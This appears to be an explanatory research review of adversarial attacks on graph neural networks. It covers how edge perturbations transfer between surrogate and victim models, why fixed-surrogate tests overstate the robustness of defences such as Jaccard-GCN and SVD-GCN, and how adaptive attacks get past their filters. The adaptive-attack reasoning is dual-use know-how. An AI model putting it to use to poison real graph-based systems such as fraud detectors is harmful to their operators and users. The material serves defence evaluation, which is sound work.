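The Nettack experiments did not establish whether the column network was robust or the attack transferred badly to it. Later experiments test the same victim model twice, once under an attack transferred from another model and once under an attack computed on the victim itself. The difference between the two results shows how much effectiveness the attack lost in transfer.

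### From a GCN to its linear relative

Simple graph convolution (SGC) is a GCN without the ReLU step, so its two-layer version has the same form as the surrogate in Nettack and Metattack. Those attacks compute perturbations on the linear model and apply them to a GCN. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, did the reverse, computing four attacks on a GCN and applying the perturbations to SGC.

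Their attacks are versions of PGD, the min-max attack and Meta-Train that aim the budget at fragile nodes. The loss of each node $u$ gets the weight

$$w(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{aK(u)}},$$

where $K(u)$ is the number of edge changes that a smoothed version of the model provably withstands at that node. To estimate it, the attacker makes random changes to the graph many times and counts how often the prediction stays the same. With $a=1$, a node that withstands no changes gets a weight of 0.5, and one that withstands three gets 0.05.

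The table gives the accuracy of both models on Cora with a budget of 15, apparently a percentage of the edges.

| Attack computed on the GCN | GCN | SGC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy loss (evasion) | 71% | 73% |
| PGD with margin loss (evasion) | 73% | 76% |
| Min-max (poisoning) | 63% | 66% |
| Meta-Train (poisoning) | 65% | 67% |

The GCN's accuracy on the clean graph was 84%. If SGC started from about the same level, the transferred attacks caused a drop in its accuracy 73% to 89% as large as the GCN's. That share is high, but this is unsurprising because the two models are so similar. Wang and colleagues also attacked SGC directly, but they report only that the new weights improved those attacks by 6% to 12%, so it is unclear how much further a direct attack would have lowered SGC's accuracy.

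### Eight models and each other's attacks

Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for an undefended GCN and seven defended models, then applied each model's attack to all the others. Two of the defences, RGCN and Pro-GNN, also appeared in Peng and Xu's tests. The other five work as follows:

- Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes whose features overlap too little.
- SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest patterns.
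- GNNGuard gives more weight to edges between similar nodes and drops those between the least similar.
- GRAND averages randomly masked features over each node's surroundings and passes the result to an ordinary network.
- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with a softened median.

The attacks were untargeted, on Cora-ML, with budgets of up to 15% of the edges. To compare them across budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues used the relative area under the curve,

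$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db.$$

Here $c(b)$ is the victim's accuracy when the attacker may change a share $b$ of the edges, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of an ordinary network that ignores the graph. The two are equal at $b_0$, and with any larger budget the operator would do better to discard the graph. RAUC is the area, rescaled so that 0% corresponds to the ordinary network and 100% to perfect accuracy. A lower RAUC means a stronger attack.

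The attack designed for the victim did the most damage in 15 of the 16 cases (eight victims, each under poisoning and evasion). In the remaining case, an attack made for another model did more. An attacker who can see the victim could also have used that altered graph, so the designed attack was not the strongest one available.

Many victims were nevertheless vulnerable to an attack from at least one other model, and attacks made on Pro-GNN transferred especially well. This is a little surprising, since the usual source in the literature is a plain GCN. It may have helped that Mujkanovic and colleagues started their Meta-PGD search on Pro-GNN from a strong perturbation found on the GCN, so the result was in effect optimised against both models.

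They then started the Meta-PGD attacks on GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC from a perturbation found on Pro-GNN. Starting from the GCN's perturbation did not produce a strong enough attack on either. This supports the view that Pro-GNN is the better source, but reusing its perturbation means that the poisoning attacks in the matrix are not independent. GRAND's attack may work on Pro-GNN partly because it started from an attack on Pro-GNN.

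Mujkanovic and colleagues also combined attacks from two or three source models. For poisoning, RGCN and Pro-GNN were the strongest or nearly the strongest pair against every victim. Adding Soft-Median-GDC to them made the strongest group of three, but this group did only marginally more damage than the pair. For evasion, the pairs differed less clearly, and no group of three stood out.

The results for pairs and groups of three sources appear to use whichever source's attack did the most damage to the victim. A researcher can find that attack by testing each altered graph on the victim, but a gray-box attacker has to choose one without seeing the victim's accuracy. These results may therefore overstate how much damage a real attacker could do.

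### Models that treat distant neighbours alike

The transfer tests by Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, group models by how they combine the values of neighbouring nodes. Many graph models can be understood as looking for node values that stay close to the original ones and don't differ much across edges. They approximately minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \rho(y_{ij}) + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i - f_i^{(0)}\rVert^2,$$

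where $f_i^{(0)}$ is node $i$'s value before the averaging, $f_i$ is its value afterwards, and $y_{ij}$ is the difference across the edge between $i$ and $j$. The models differ in the penalty $\rho$. For a GCN it is essentially $y^2$, and there is no $\lambda$ term. For SoftMedian, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, three defences with quite different architectures, it is roughly $y$, which gives them the name $\ell_1$ models. The defence that Hou and colleagues propose, RUNG, uses $y - y^2/2\gamma$ up to a threshold $\gamma$ and a constant beyond it.

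The slope of the penalty measures how strongly an edge pulls the values of its two nodes together before any normalisation. The table uses $\gamma=3$.

| Difference across the edge | GCN | $\ell_1$ models | RUNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

An attacker of a GCN gains most by adding edges between very different nodes. Against an $\ell_1$ model, a larger difference between the nodes does not increase an edge's effect, and against RUNG an edge between very different nodes has no effect.

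Hou and colleagues transferred untargeted evasion attacks between pairs of models on Cora-ML. The most effective attacks on $\ell_1$ models were those computed on other $\ell_1$ models. TWIRLS was an exception, which they attribute to its having only one layer that reweights edges, so it does not always reach the solution that the $\ell_1$ penalty implies. Attacks computed on RUNG worked better on robust models such as SoftMedian than on undefended or weakly defended ones.

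The table of slopes suggests why attacks made on RUNG transfer poorly to a GCN. As Hou and colleagues observed, attacks on RUNG concentrate on edges whose endpoints differ little, because only those edges still influence it. The same edges have less influence on a GCN than the ones a GCN attacker would choose. Poor transfer doesn't extend to defended models in general, since Pro-GNN is also defended and was a strong source in the other study.

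Hou and colleagues attacked each model directly and with perturbations transferred from a two-layer GCN. The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML when the attacker changes 10% of the edges. The last column is the accuracy lost to the transferred attack divided by the accuracy lost to the direct one.

| Victim | Clean | Attack from a GCN | Direct attack | Share of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 70.6 | 69.6 | 94% |
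| Pro-GNN | 85.6 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 88% |
| RGCN | 85.7 | 72.7 | 69.1 | 78% |
| GAT | 83.5 | 75.1 | 71.2 | 68% |
| SoftMedian | 85.0 | 79.0 | 75.5 | 63% |
| GRAND | 86.1 | 76.4 | 70.7 | 63% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7 | 74.1 | 68.3 | 62% |
| TWIRLS | 84.2 | 79.7 | 72.9 | 40% |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 78.1 | 70.2 | 39% |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 82.9 | 75.7 | 19% |

The attack transferred almost completely to another GCN and to Pro-GNN, which trains a GCN on a cleaned graph. It did about two fifths as much damage as a direct attack on GNNGuard and TWIRLS, and a fifth as much on RUNG. A stronger direct attack would lower these fractions.

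The pattern on Citeseer is similar, with shares of 91% for the GCN, 86% for Pro-GNN and 31% for GNNGuard. The Citeseer figures for SoftMedian are unreliable because they are the same under both attacks at every budget, which looks like a copying error.

### Why do perturbations transfer?

The models have a lot in common. Six of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked are modified GCNs. The seventh, GRAND, also averages features over neighbours, using the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix. Like the models attacked with Nettack, all seven rely on linked nodes tending to be alike. In the study's version of Cora-ML, 80% of edges join nodes of the same class, as do 74% in Citeseer. An edge between dissimilar nodes can harm any model that cannot ignore it.

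The successful attacks differ mainly where a defence does ignore such edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared the edges that their strongest attacks changed:

- Attacks on GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features, which presumably get past its filter.
- Attacks on Jaccard-GCN avoided pairs with no features in common, because the defence deletes those edges.
- Attacks on SVD-GCN joined nodes with very many links. The approximation preserves changes at those nodes and discards most others.
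- Attacks on GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC deleted more edges than attacks on the other models, although additions were still the majority.

An attacker targeting a GCN has no reason to avoid edges that a defence would filter out, and these edges waste part of the budget. This fits the low share for GNNGuard in the table but explains GRAND less well. Successful attacks on GRAND joined nodes at least as dissimilar as those joined by attacks on the GCN, yet the attack transferred from a GCN kept only 63% of its damage on GRAND.

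Results with Nettack suggest that the form of the surrogate matters more than its exact weights. Nettack normally trains its own linear GCN, but Mujkanovic and colleagues also ran it with weights taken from the victim, which rarely made the attack stronger. This may be because two models trained on the same labels learn weights that match nodes to classes in similar ways.

#### Gradient alignment

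A more general account, which applies to images as well as graphs, compares the gradients of the two models. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the input and $g_v$ that of the victim's. For a small change $\delta$, the victim's loss rises by about $g_v\cdot\delta$. An attacker who takes a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient raises it by

$$g_v\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\, g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_v\rVert\cos\varphi,$$

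where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack would raise it by $\varepsilon\lVert g_v\rVert$, so the transferred attack achieves a share $\cos\varphi$ of the possible increase. If the gradients are at right angles, the attack has no effect to this approximation. A victim with large gradients suffers more from both attacks.

An attacker on a graph changes a few whole edges, so transfer depends on whether the surrogate and the victim give the highest scores to the same few changes. Suppose the models score four possible changes as follows, the victim's filter removes edge $b$, and the effects of separate changes add together.

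| Change | Score on the surrogate | Score on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 5 | 4 |
| $b$ | 4 | 0 |
| $c$ | 1 | 3 |
| $d$ | 0 | 1 |

With a budget of two, the attack computed on the surrogate picks $a$ and $b$ and does 4 units of damage to the victim. A direct attack would pick $a$ and $c$ and do 7. The transferred attack therefore achieves 57% of the direct attack's damage, although the cosine between the two lists of scores is 0.70. In a real graph, the cosine would also include millions of pairs that neither attack would choose, so it could be a poor guide to transfer.

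#### Surrogate complexity

In this account, a surrogate's complexity matters because a flexible model can fit the same labels in many ways. Its gradients then depend more on randomness in a single training run, so an attack that follows them may exploit quirks that the victim doesn't share. A simple surrogate should have fewer quirks, and the success of the linear GCN as a surrogate is consistent with this.

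Pro-GNN appears to be a counterexample to the idea that simpler models make better surrogates. It learns a weight for every possible edge as well as the weights of a GCN, so it is much more flexible than a plain GCN, yet it was the better source of perturbations. Neither Mujkanovic and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues varied a surrogate's complexity alone or reported how well the models' gradients aligned. For graphs, the edges that attacks choose directly support shared averaging as an explanation for transfer, while alignment and complexity are plausible explanations carried over from other kinds of data.

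### Robust surrogates for images

An experiment on images led to a different conclusion about whether robust models make good surrogates. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 image classifiers on attacked images so that they would classify such images correctly, a method called adversarial training. They compared these classifiers with standard versions of the same architectures.

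The transfer test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in both versions. It covered 2,000 images, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one and carries over gradients from earlier steps. AtkSE uses similar techniques for graph edges.

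The table gives the victims' average accuracy on the attacked images, where each figure covers 32 pairs of models.

| Surrogate | Victims with adversarial training | Standard victims |
|---|---|---|
| With adversarial training | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Surrogates with adversarial training produced the stronger attacks in both columns, even against standard victims, whose training is closer to that of a standard surrogate. Their advantage was much larger against victims that also had adversarial training. Awad and colleagues suggest that such models learn similar features and therefore share weaknesses. The two columns are harder to compare with each other, because adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on clean images.

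RUNG showed the opposite pattern against undefended graph models, but the cases differ in two ways. RUNG is robust because its architecture ignores certain edges, so an attack on it has to avoid the changes that hurt a GCN most. Adversarial training doesn't change the architecture. Attacks on images can also adjust every pixel slightly, while whole edges can only be added or removed.

A closer parallel would use an ordinary GCN with adversarial training as the surrogate. Hou and colleagues applied adversarial training to RUNG, but they report only that it made RUNG more robust. The image result and Pro-GNN's strength as a source are both reasons to try adversarially trained surrogates on graphs, but they don't establish that these would work.

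### The effect of the random seed

An attack can fail to transfer even between two copies of the same model. The random seed determines a model's starting weights and other random choices in training, so two copies trained on the same data with different seeds can reach similar accuracy with different weights.

Transfer between models matters most when an attacker uses an evasion attack such as PGD for poisoning, because the operator then trains a new model with a seed that the attacker doesn't know. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tried this on Pro-GNN, the perturbations were effective only if the new model had the same seed as the attacked model. A GCN was also more vulnerable when the seeds matched, but the difference was smaller.

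This is because PGD optimizes the perturbation for one particular set of weights. Suppose that adding edge $a$ makes a model with seed 1 misclassify ten nodes but has no effect under any other seed, while adding edge $b$ makes the model misclassify six nodes under every seed. An attacker who sees only the model with seed 1 will choose $a$ and probably achieve nothing. An attacker with several models can see that $b$ is better.

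Mujkanovic and colleagues did this by training several auxiliary models on the clean graph with different seeds and picking one at random for each PGD step. If the choice is uniform among $K$ models with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, the steps on average follow the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_k}(A+P)\big),$$

where $P$ again contains the fractional edge changes. This rewards changes that harm many of the models. The method removed much of the dependence on the seed. Pro-GNN is slow to train, so they left out one of its most expensive training terms, the one that favours a low-rank graph, when they trained the auxiliary models. This did not weaken the attack.

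Varying the seed doesn't always help. GRAND masks features at random during training, and when Mujkanovic and colleagues computed meta-gradients through that training, the changing masks made the search very noisy. They got better results by using the same seed at every step of the search.

Hou and colleagues' results suggest that an attack often loses only a little strength when the victim's weights differ from the surrogate's. An attack computed on one RUNG model was only slightly weaker against a second RUNG model with different weights than an attack computed directly on the second model. On Cora-ML, transferring an attack from one GCN to another reduced its effect by one percentage point out of 15. Both were evasion tests, though, so the victim did not train on the altered graph. In a poisoning test, training the victim with the attacker's seed gives the attacker information that a gray-box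 attacker would not have.

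## Why can a fixed surrogate overstate a defence's robustness?

An attack that transfers poorly leaves the victim's accuracy high, even if other changes to the graph would ruin its predictions. If a researcher tests every defence on the same altered graph, computed by attacking an undefended GCN, the remaining accuracy can therefore overstate a defence's worst-case robustness, but it can't understate it, apart from random variation between training runs.

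### The surrogate's worst graph is only one of many

Let $\mathrm{Acc}_f(G')$ be the accuracy of a victim $f$ on the test nodes after a poisoning or evasion attack has changed the graph to $G'$. The worst-case robustness of $f$ is its lowest accuracy on any graph within the budget:

$$R(f) = \min_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \mathrm{Acc}_f(G').$$

A test with a fixed surrogate $s$ looks instead for the graph that does the most harm to $s$,

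$$G_s = \arg\min_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \mathrm{Acc}_s(G'),$$

and then measures the victim's accuracy on it. Since $G_s$ is itself within the budget, it is one of the graphs over which $R(f)$ takes the minimum. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f(G_s) \ge R(f).$$

Suppose the budget allowed only three graphs. The surrogate scores 50%, 60% and 70% on them, and the victim scores 75%, 55% and 80%. The researcher picks the first graph, because the surrogate scores lowest on it, and reports 75% for the victim, even though the victim's worst case is 55%, on the second graph.

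The inequality holds however similar or different the two models are, and even if the search misses the surrogate's true worst graph, because it requires only that the altered graph be within the budget. In a poisoning test, accuracy varies with the random seed, so both sides of the inequality should be averages over many training runs.

The gap is zero when no permitted graph harms the victim more than $G_s$ does. This happens if the two models rank all the permitted graphs in the same order, but it is enough for them to share a worst graph. A better search on the surrogate doesn't necessarily narrow the gap, because a graph that harms the surrogate more may harm the victim less.

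If a transferred attack on a single node makes the victim's prediction wrong, measured robustness equals worst-case robustness for that node. If the attack fails, a different change might still succeed. A transferred attack can therefore disprove a claim that a defence is robust, but can't prove it. The same is true of direct attacks, which also give only an upper bound on worst-case robustness, though usually a tighter one. A lower bound requires a certificate.

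### An unequal comparison

Papers on defences usually report how much better the defended model does than a plain GCN on the same altered graph. Let $\mathrm{gap}(f) = \mathrm{Acc}_f(G_s) - R(f)$ be the amount by which the test overstates a model's robustness. For a defended model $d$ and a GCN $g$, the measured lead is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_d(G_s) - \mathrm{Acc}_g(G_s) = \big[R(d) - R(g)\big] + \big[\mathrm{gap}(d) - \mathrm{gap}(g)\big].$$

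The first bracket is the true difference in robustness, and the second is the bias of the test. If the surrogate is a GCN, the attack is computed on a near copy of the undefended GCN, so $\mathrm{gap}(g)$ is small, but the defended model differs from the surrogate and its gap may be large. If both models have a worst-case accuracy of 60%, and the GCN scores 62% in the test while the defended model scores 75%, the whole 13-point lead is bias.

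The experiments by Hou and colleagues on Cora-ML, described earlier, show that this can change a ranking. Jaccard-GCN scored 3.5 points higher than the GCN under an attack computed on a GCN, but 1.3 points lower when each model faced an attack computed on itself. GNNGuard's lead over the GCN shrank from 7.5 points to 0.6. Even GAT, which has no defence, scored a point higher than Jaccard-GCN under the attack from the GCN. A model can look robust in such a test only because it differs from the surrogate.

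Jin and colleagues made a typical comparison of this kind. They trained several models on graphs that they had altered with Metattack, whose surrogate is a linear GCN. The table gives the accuracy of three of these models for different shares of changed edges.

| Network | Model | 0% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 83.1 | 76.7 | 38.4 |
| | Jaccard-GCN | 82.4 | 81.0 | 64.6 |
| | SVD-GCN | 78.0 | 75.7 | 45.9 |
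| Citeseer | GCN | 74.5 | 72.6 | 44.3 |
| | Jaccard-GCN | 74.8 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| | SVD-GCN | 70.3 | 71.3 | 45.3 |

With 25% of the edges changed, Jaccard-GCN led the GCN by 26 points on Cora and 28 on Citeseer. Jin and colleagues took the small losses at low perturbation rates as a sign that the defences were effective. But the attack did not account for any defence, so these results can't show how much of Jaccard-GCN's lead would remain under an attack that did. Having a different architecture was not enough to score well in these tests, since GAT did no better than the GCN on Cora with 25% of the edges changed and did worse on Citeseer.

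*DeepRobust* (2020), which presents the software library that Jin and colleagues used, gives the same procedure as a worked example. The user loads a copy of Cora already altered by Metattack, tests Jaccard-GCN on it, then tests a plain GCN for comparison.

Attacking each model directly removes most of this bias, but perhaps not all. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that many researchers have developed attacks specifically for the GCN, whereas the direct attack on a new defence is often the first one designed for it. The estimate for the GCN is therefore probably closer to its true worst case. This remaining bias also favours the defence, so it can't explain why a defence fails to beat the GCN under direct attack.

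### Jaccard-GCN

Jaccard-GCN deletes suspicious edges before training. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) based it on their observation that existing attacks added edges more often than they removed them, and that the added edges tended to join the target to nodes with different features. For example, when Nettack attacked a node with three edges in Cora-ML, it removed an edge to a node with similar features and added edges to two nodes that shared no features with the target.

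Wu and colleagues first had a GCN learn a weight for every edge. On a graph altered by Nettack, an ordinary GCN misclassified the target node with a confidence of 0.998, while the GCN with learned weights classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912. The second GCN had learned low weights for most of the edges between dissimilar nodes. Wu and colleagues concluded that such edges could be deleted without learning any weights.

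To measure similarity, they use the Jaccard index. If $S_u$ is the set of words in paper $u$, then

$$J_{uv} = \frac{|S_u \cap S_v|}{|S_u \cup S_v|},$$

which is the number of words the two papers share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Two papers with 20 and 30 words that share two of them have a similarity of 2/48, or about 0.04. The defence computes this for every edge, deletes the edges at or below a threshold, and trains an ordinary GCN on what is left. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues deleted only edges with a similarity of exactly zero.

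The defence hardly changed accuracy on clean graphs (80.9% without it and 80.7% with it on Cora-ML) and added about 7.5 seconds to training. Under Nettack, a plain GCN classified 2.5% of the 40 targets correctly on both Cora-ML and Citeseer. With the defence, it classified 60% correctly on Cora-ML and 77.5% on Citeseer. The results were similar for three other attacks, and Wu and colleagues wrote that this shows "to some degree" that the defence is "attack-independent".

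That conclusion goes too far, because all four attacks choose edges to fool a GCN without a filter.

#### Why edges that pass the filter keep their effect

Let $F$ be the filter and let $\delta$ be a set of changes that involves only pairs of nodes above the threshold. The filter decides on each edge separately, using features that the attacker has not altered, so

$$F(A + \delta) = F(A) + \delta.$$

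Changes to pairs below the threshold have no effect, so a sensible attacker won't make any, and all of the attacker's changes will reach the GCN behind the filter. The filter therefore limits which pairs the attacker can usefully change, but not how many. It helps only to the extent that changes to the remaining pairs do less damage.

A defence that filters edges usually still leaves an attacker plenty of node pairs to connect. The version of Cora-ML used by Mujkanovic and colleagues has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, so there are about 3.1 million pairs, and a 5% budget allows 253 changes. Even a filter that ruled out 99% of the pairs would leave about 31,000. Successful attacks on Jaccard-GCN also joined nodes of different classes about as often as attacks on a plain GCN did. Papers on different subjects often share at least one word, so a shared word is weak evidence that two papers are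 on the same subject.

The filter also can't restore edges that the attacker deletes, although this matters less because most attacks mainly add edges. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, 181 of Metattack's 183 changes on Citeseer were additions, with a budget of 5%. An attacker who can also edit features could give two dissimilar papers a word in common, which is enough to pass a threshold of zero.

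#### A filter in the target-node example

In the earlier example, the target has evidence +1, its neighbours have +2 and +1, and the prediction is correct if the mean is positive. Suppose the defence deletes every edge with a similarity below 0.05, and the target's two original edges are above that threshold.

| Added edge | Similarity | Mean without the filter | Mean with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
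| None | – | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| To a node with −5 | 0.01 | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| To a node with −4.5 | 0.08 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

An attacker who uses an undefended surrogate picks the −5 node, because that lowers the mean the most. The filter deletes the edge, the mean stays at 1.33, and the target looks safe. An attacker who takes the filter into account picks the −4.5 node, whose edge the filter keeps. The mean falls to $(1+2+1-4.5)/4 = -0.125$, and the prediction is wrong.

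With the −5 edge, the undefended model fails and the defended one succeeds, but both fail with the −4.5 edge. The defence would have protected this target against any single added edge only if every node with evidence below −4 had a similarity to the target of less than 0.05.

Raising the threshold to 0.10 would block the −4.5 edge but also delete more genuine edges. In the example from Wu and colleagues, the similar neighbour that Nettack disconnected had a similarity of only 0.113, so an edge worth keeping can score only slightly above that threshold.

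### SVD-GCN

SVD-GCN replaces the graph with a simplified copy. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, start from the singular value decomposition, which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

Each $u_i$ and $v_i$ is a list with one number per node, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how much the pattern $u_i v_i^\top$ contributes to $A$. Keeping only the $r$ largest terms gives the best rank-$r$ approximation of $A$. The defence trains a GCN on this approximation and approximates the feature matrix in the same way. Entezari and colleagues got the best results with $r=10$, which is small compared with the 2,110 rows of Citeseer's adjacency matrix.

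They chose this method because Nettack mostly altered the small singular values, which the approximation discards. They also expect the approximation to remove an attack if the largest singular value of the matrix of edge changes is smaller than $\sigma_r$, the smallest singular value the approximation keeps. With a budget of $d+2$, Nettack adds or removes up to $d+2$ edges at a target with $d$ links, so the largest singular value of its changes is at most $\sqrt{d+2}$, or 3 for a target with seven links. With $r=10$, they estimated that less than 0.4% of the nodes in each of their three networks have too many links for this to work.

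The defence raised the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly under Nettack from 2% to 64% on Citeseer and from 1% to 59% on Cora-ML. On clean graphs, it lowered the share from 83% to 80% on Citeseer and from 82% to 76% on Cora-ML, because the approximation also discards genuine structure.

The mathematical argument considers the size of a change but not its direction. The approximation keeps even a small change if the change lies along one of the retained patterns. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimate how much of an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ survives with the weight

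$$W_{ij} = \tfrac12\,(P_{ii} + P_{jj}), \qquad P_{ii} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_{ki}^2,$$

where $v_{ki}$ is node $i$'s entry in the $k$-th retained list. The values $P_{ii}$ over all nodes add up to $r$. With $r=10$ and 2,110 nodes, the average is less than 0.005, so the approximation removes almost all of a typical added edge. But the strongest patterns usually have a few large entries, mostly at nodes with very many links. If two such nodes have values of 0.9 and 0.7, about 80% of an edge between them survives.

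An attacker can therefore multiply the estimated effect of each edge by $W_{ij}$ and choose the edges with the highest products. Nettack ignores these weights and uses its budget on edges that the approximation removes. Attacks adapted this way changed the large singular values more than attacks on a GCN did, and they broke the defence (the next section gives the losses). Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that some effective attacks on a plain GCN changed the large singular values, so the pattern that Entezari and colleagues saw in Nettack doesn't hold for all attacks.

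#### An early attack on the defence

Entezari and colleagues attacked their own defence, which was unusual at the time. Their attack, LowBlow, takes the matrix of Nettack's changes, replaces some of its largest singular values and vectors with those of the clean graph, and adds the result to the clean graph. Under LowBlow, the defended GCN classified 31% of the targets correctly on Citeseer and 35% on Cora-ML, about half as many as under Nettack.

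They argued that LowBlow was not a serious threat because it noticeably changed the distribution of links per node. When they allowed only edges that preserved this distribution, the attack again affected mainly the small singular values, and the defence worked. They concluded that unnoticeable attacks can't get past the defence.

One failed attempt doesn't establish this. LowBlow also isn't a valid test of worst-case robustness. It produces a dense matrix of fractional changes instead of adding or deleting a few whole edges, so the altered graph lies outside the budget and the inequality above doesn't apply. The attack by Mujkanovic and colleagues keeps to the budget but has no limit on the degree distribution. They defend this partly by citing Zügner and Günnemann's finding that such a limit hardly weakened Metattack. But that finding concerns attacks on undefended models, and those attacks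 don't depend on edges between well-connected nodes.

Another reason to doubt that the limit would protect SVD-GCN is that Nettack's test depends mainly on the sum of the logarithms of the nodes' degrees. Adding an edge between nodes with 50 and 80 links raises this sum by 0.03, while adding one between two nodes with two links each raises it by 0.81. The test should therefore allow many new edges between well-connected nodes, although Mujkanovic and colleagues did not report an attack on SVD-GCN under this limit.

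Both defences follow a pattern that Mujkanovic and colleagues found in several papers. Researchers study the edges that one attack (often Nettack) adds, find a property that distinguishes them from ordinary edges, and build a filter on that property. If they then test the filter against the same attack, or another attack on the same kind of surrogate, it is almost guaranteed to succeed.

### Two kinds of overstatement

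A defence's score under a fixed surrogate can be too high in two senses. It can exceed the worst-case accuracy $R(f)$, which assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. It can also exceed the accuracy that would remain under a gray-box attacker who knows only the data but chooses the surrogate freely. Let $M$ be the set of models such an attacker could train, including the fixed surrogate $s$. Then

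$$R(f) \le \min_{m \in M} \mathrm{Acc}_f(G_m) \le \mathrm{Acc}_f(G_s).$$

The middle term is the best result a gray-box attacker could get with a single surrogate, although the attacker can't tell in advance which surrogate will achieve it. A defence might keep 78% accuracy under an attack from a GCN, 72% under an attack from a separately trained copy of itself, and 70% in the worst case. The GCN test would then overstate the defence's robustness by 8 points relative to the worst case and by 6 points relative to the attack from the copy.

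The set $M$ can include copies of published defences. Once a defence is public, a gray-box attacker can train it on the same graph and labels, attack the copy and transfer the result to the victim. The copy's weights will differ from the victim's, but the earlier experiments with random seeds showed that this often weakens the attack only slightly, and averaging over several copies makes the difference smaller still.

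For Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, the attacker hardly needs the copy's weights to predict which edges will survive. Jaccard-GCN's filter depends only on the node features, which the attacker has, and the threshold. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can choose node pairs similar enough to pass any plausible one. SVD-GCN's filter depends on the graph and the rank $r$. The weights $W_{ij}$ can only grow as $r$ increases, so an attacker who plans for a low rank is also prepared for higher ones.

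The attacker may not know which defence the operator uses. It could look for edges that pass several filters at once, but this leaves fewer candidates and probably weakens the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that SVD-GCN would partly withstand the altered graphs they made for other models, although it fails against an attack designed for it. An operator who keeps the choice of defence secret may therefore gain some real protection.

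### Is a transfer test realistic?

Supporters of transfer tests can reply that a real attacker rarely has access to the victim model. For this reason, even Mujkanovic and colleagues, who recommend direct attacks, accept that transferred attacks are relevant to security. Jin and colleagues also say that attackers usually lack the information a white-box attack requires, and they justify white-box attacks as a way to assess the worst case.

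Some attackers may download Nettack or Metattack and run it with its usual surrogate, and a test with that surrogate measures how well a defence resists them. If most of a platform's attackers are like this, a filter that takes little compute, such as Jaccard-GCN, may be worth using even if its worst-case robustness is no better than a plain GCN's.

An attacker who can't see the victim model doesn't have to assume that it is an undefended GCN. Fraudsters have a financial reason to try other surrogates, and they can read the same papers as the operator. Testing with a fixed surrogate therefore assumes that the attacker both lacks access to the victim and ignores the published defences. The first assumption is reasonable for outsiders, but the second is much harder to justify for a defence meant to stay in use after publication.

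The reply also doesn't support the stronger claims papers often make. A good score against one GCN-based attack doesn't show that a defence is robust in general, or that it is more robust than the GCN in the comparison. Operators also have a practical reason to test a model by attacking it directly. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that a model which withstands an attacker with full knowledge is less likely to have weaknesses that a real attacker could find, so the operator may not have to patch the defence each time attackers adapt.

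## How much robustness was lost when seven defences were attacked directly?

We can work out on paper why Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN fail, but this doesn't show how many other defences would fail, or how badly. To find out, Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for those two defences and five others, and compared the damage with that done by attacks transferred from a plain GCN. In earlier work on image classifiers, Carlini and Wagner had circumvented ten methods for detecting attacked images, and Athalye and colleagues had broken seven of the nine defences they studied. Graph researchers, however, had mostly continued to test their defences with transferred attacks.

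### The choice of defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by whether they improve the graph, the training or the architecture. They divided these groups further and took one defence from each subgroup, usually the most cited one with public code. They made one exception, taking both Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN from the subgroup that cleans the graph without using labels, because the two are popular and work on unrelated principles.

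The seven defences were chosen before any experiments were run, and results were reported for all of them, so they were not selected because they broke. But they make up only 14% of the 49 defences, and all date from 2019 to 2021. The sample also leaves out ten defences based on robust training, such as adversarial training, and three that fitted no other group.

### How the tests worked

The experiments used versions of Cora-ML with 2,485 nodes and Citeseer with 2,110 nodes. In each of five random splits, 10% of the nodes were used for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Each defence was tested against targeted and untargeted attacks, both as poisoning and as evasion.

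The untargeted attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. The targeted attacks had 120 target nodes per split, 20 from each of six groups that ranged from nodes with one edge to nodes with 15 to 25 edges. Each targeted attack could make up to twice as many edge changes as its target had edges.

Mujkanovic and colleagues call an attack non-adaptive if it is computed on a GCN with commonly used settings, sometimes in its linear form, and then applied to the defence. Their adaptive attacks use full knowledge of the defended model, including its weights. The table lists the methods used for each type. FGA, the fast gradient attack, computes the gradient once to estimate which edge flips would help the attack most, then makes those flips. The greedy brute-force attack tries every possible single edge change, keeps the best one and repeats.

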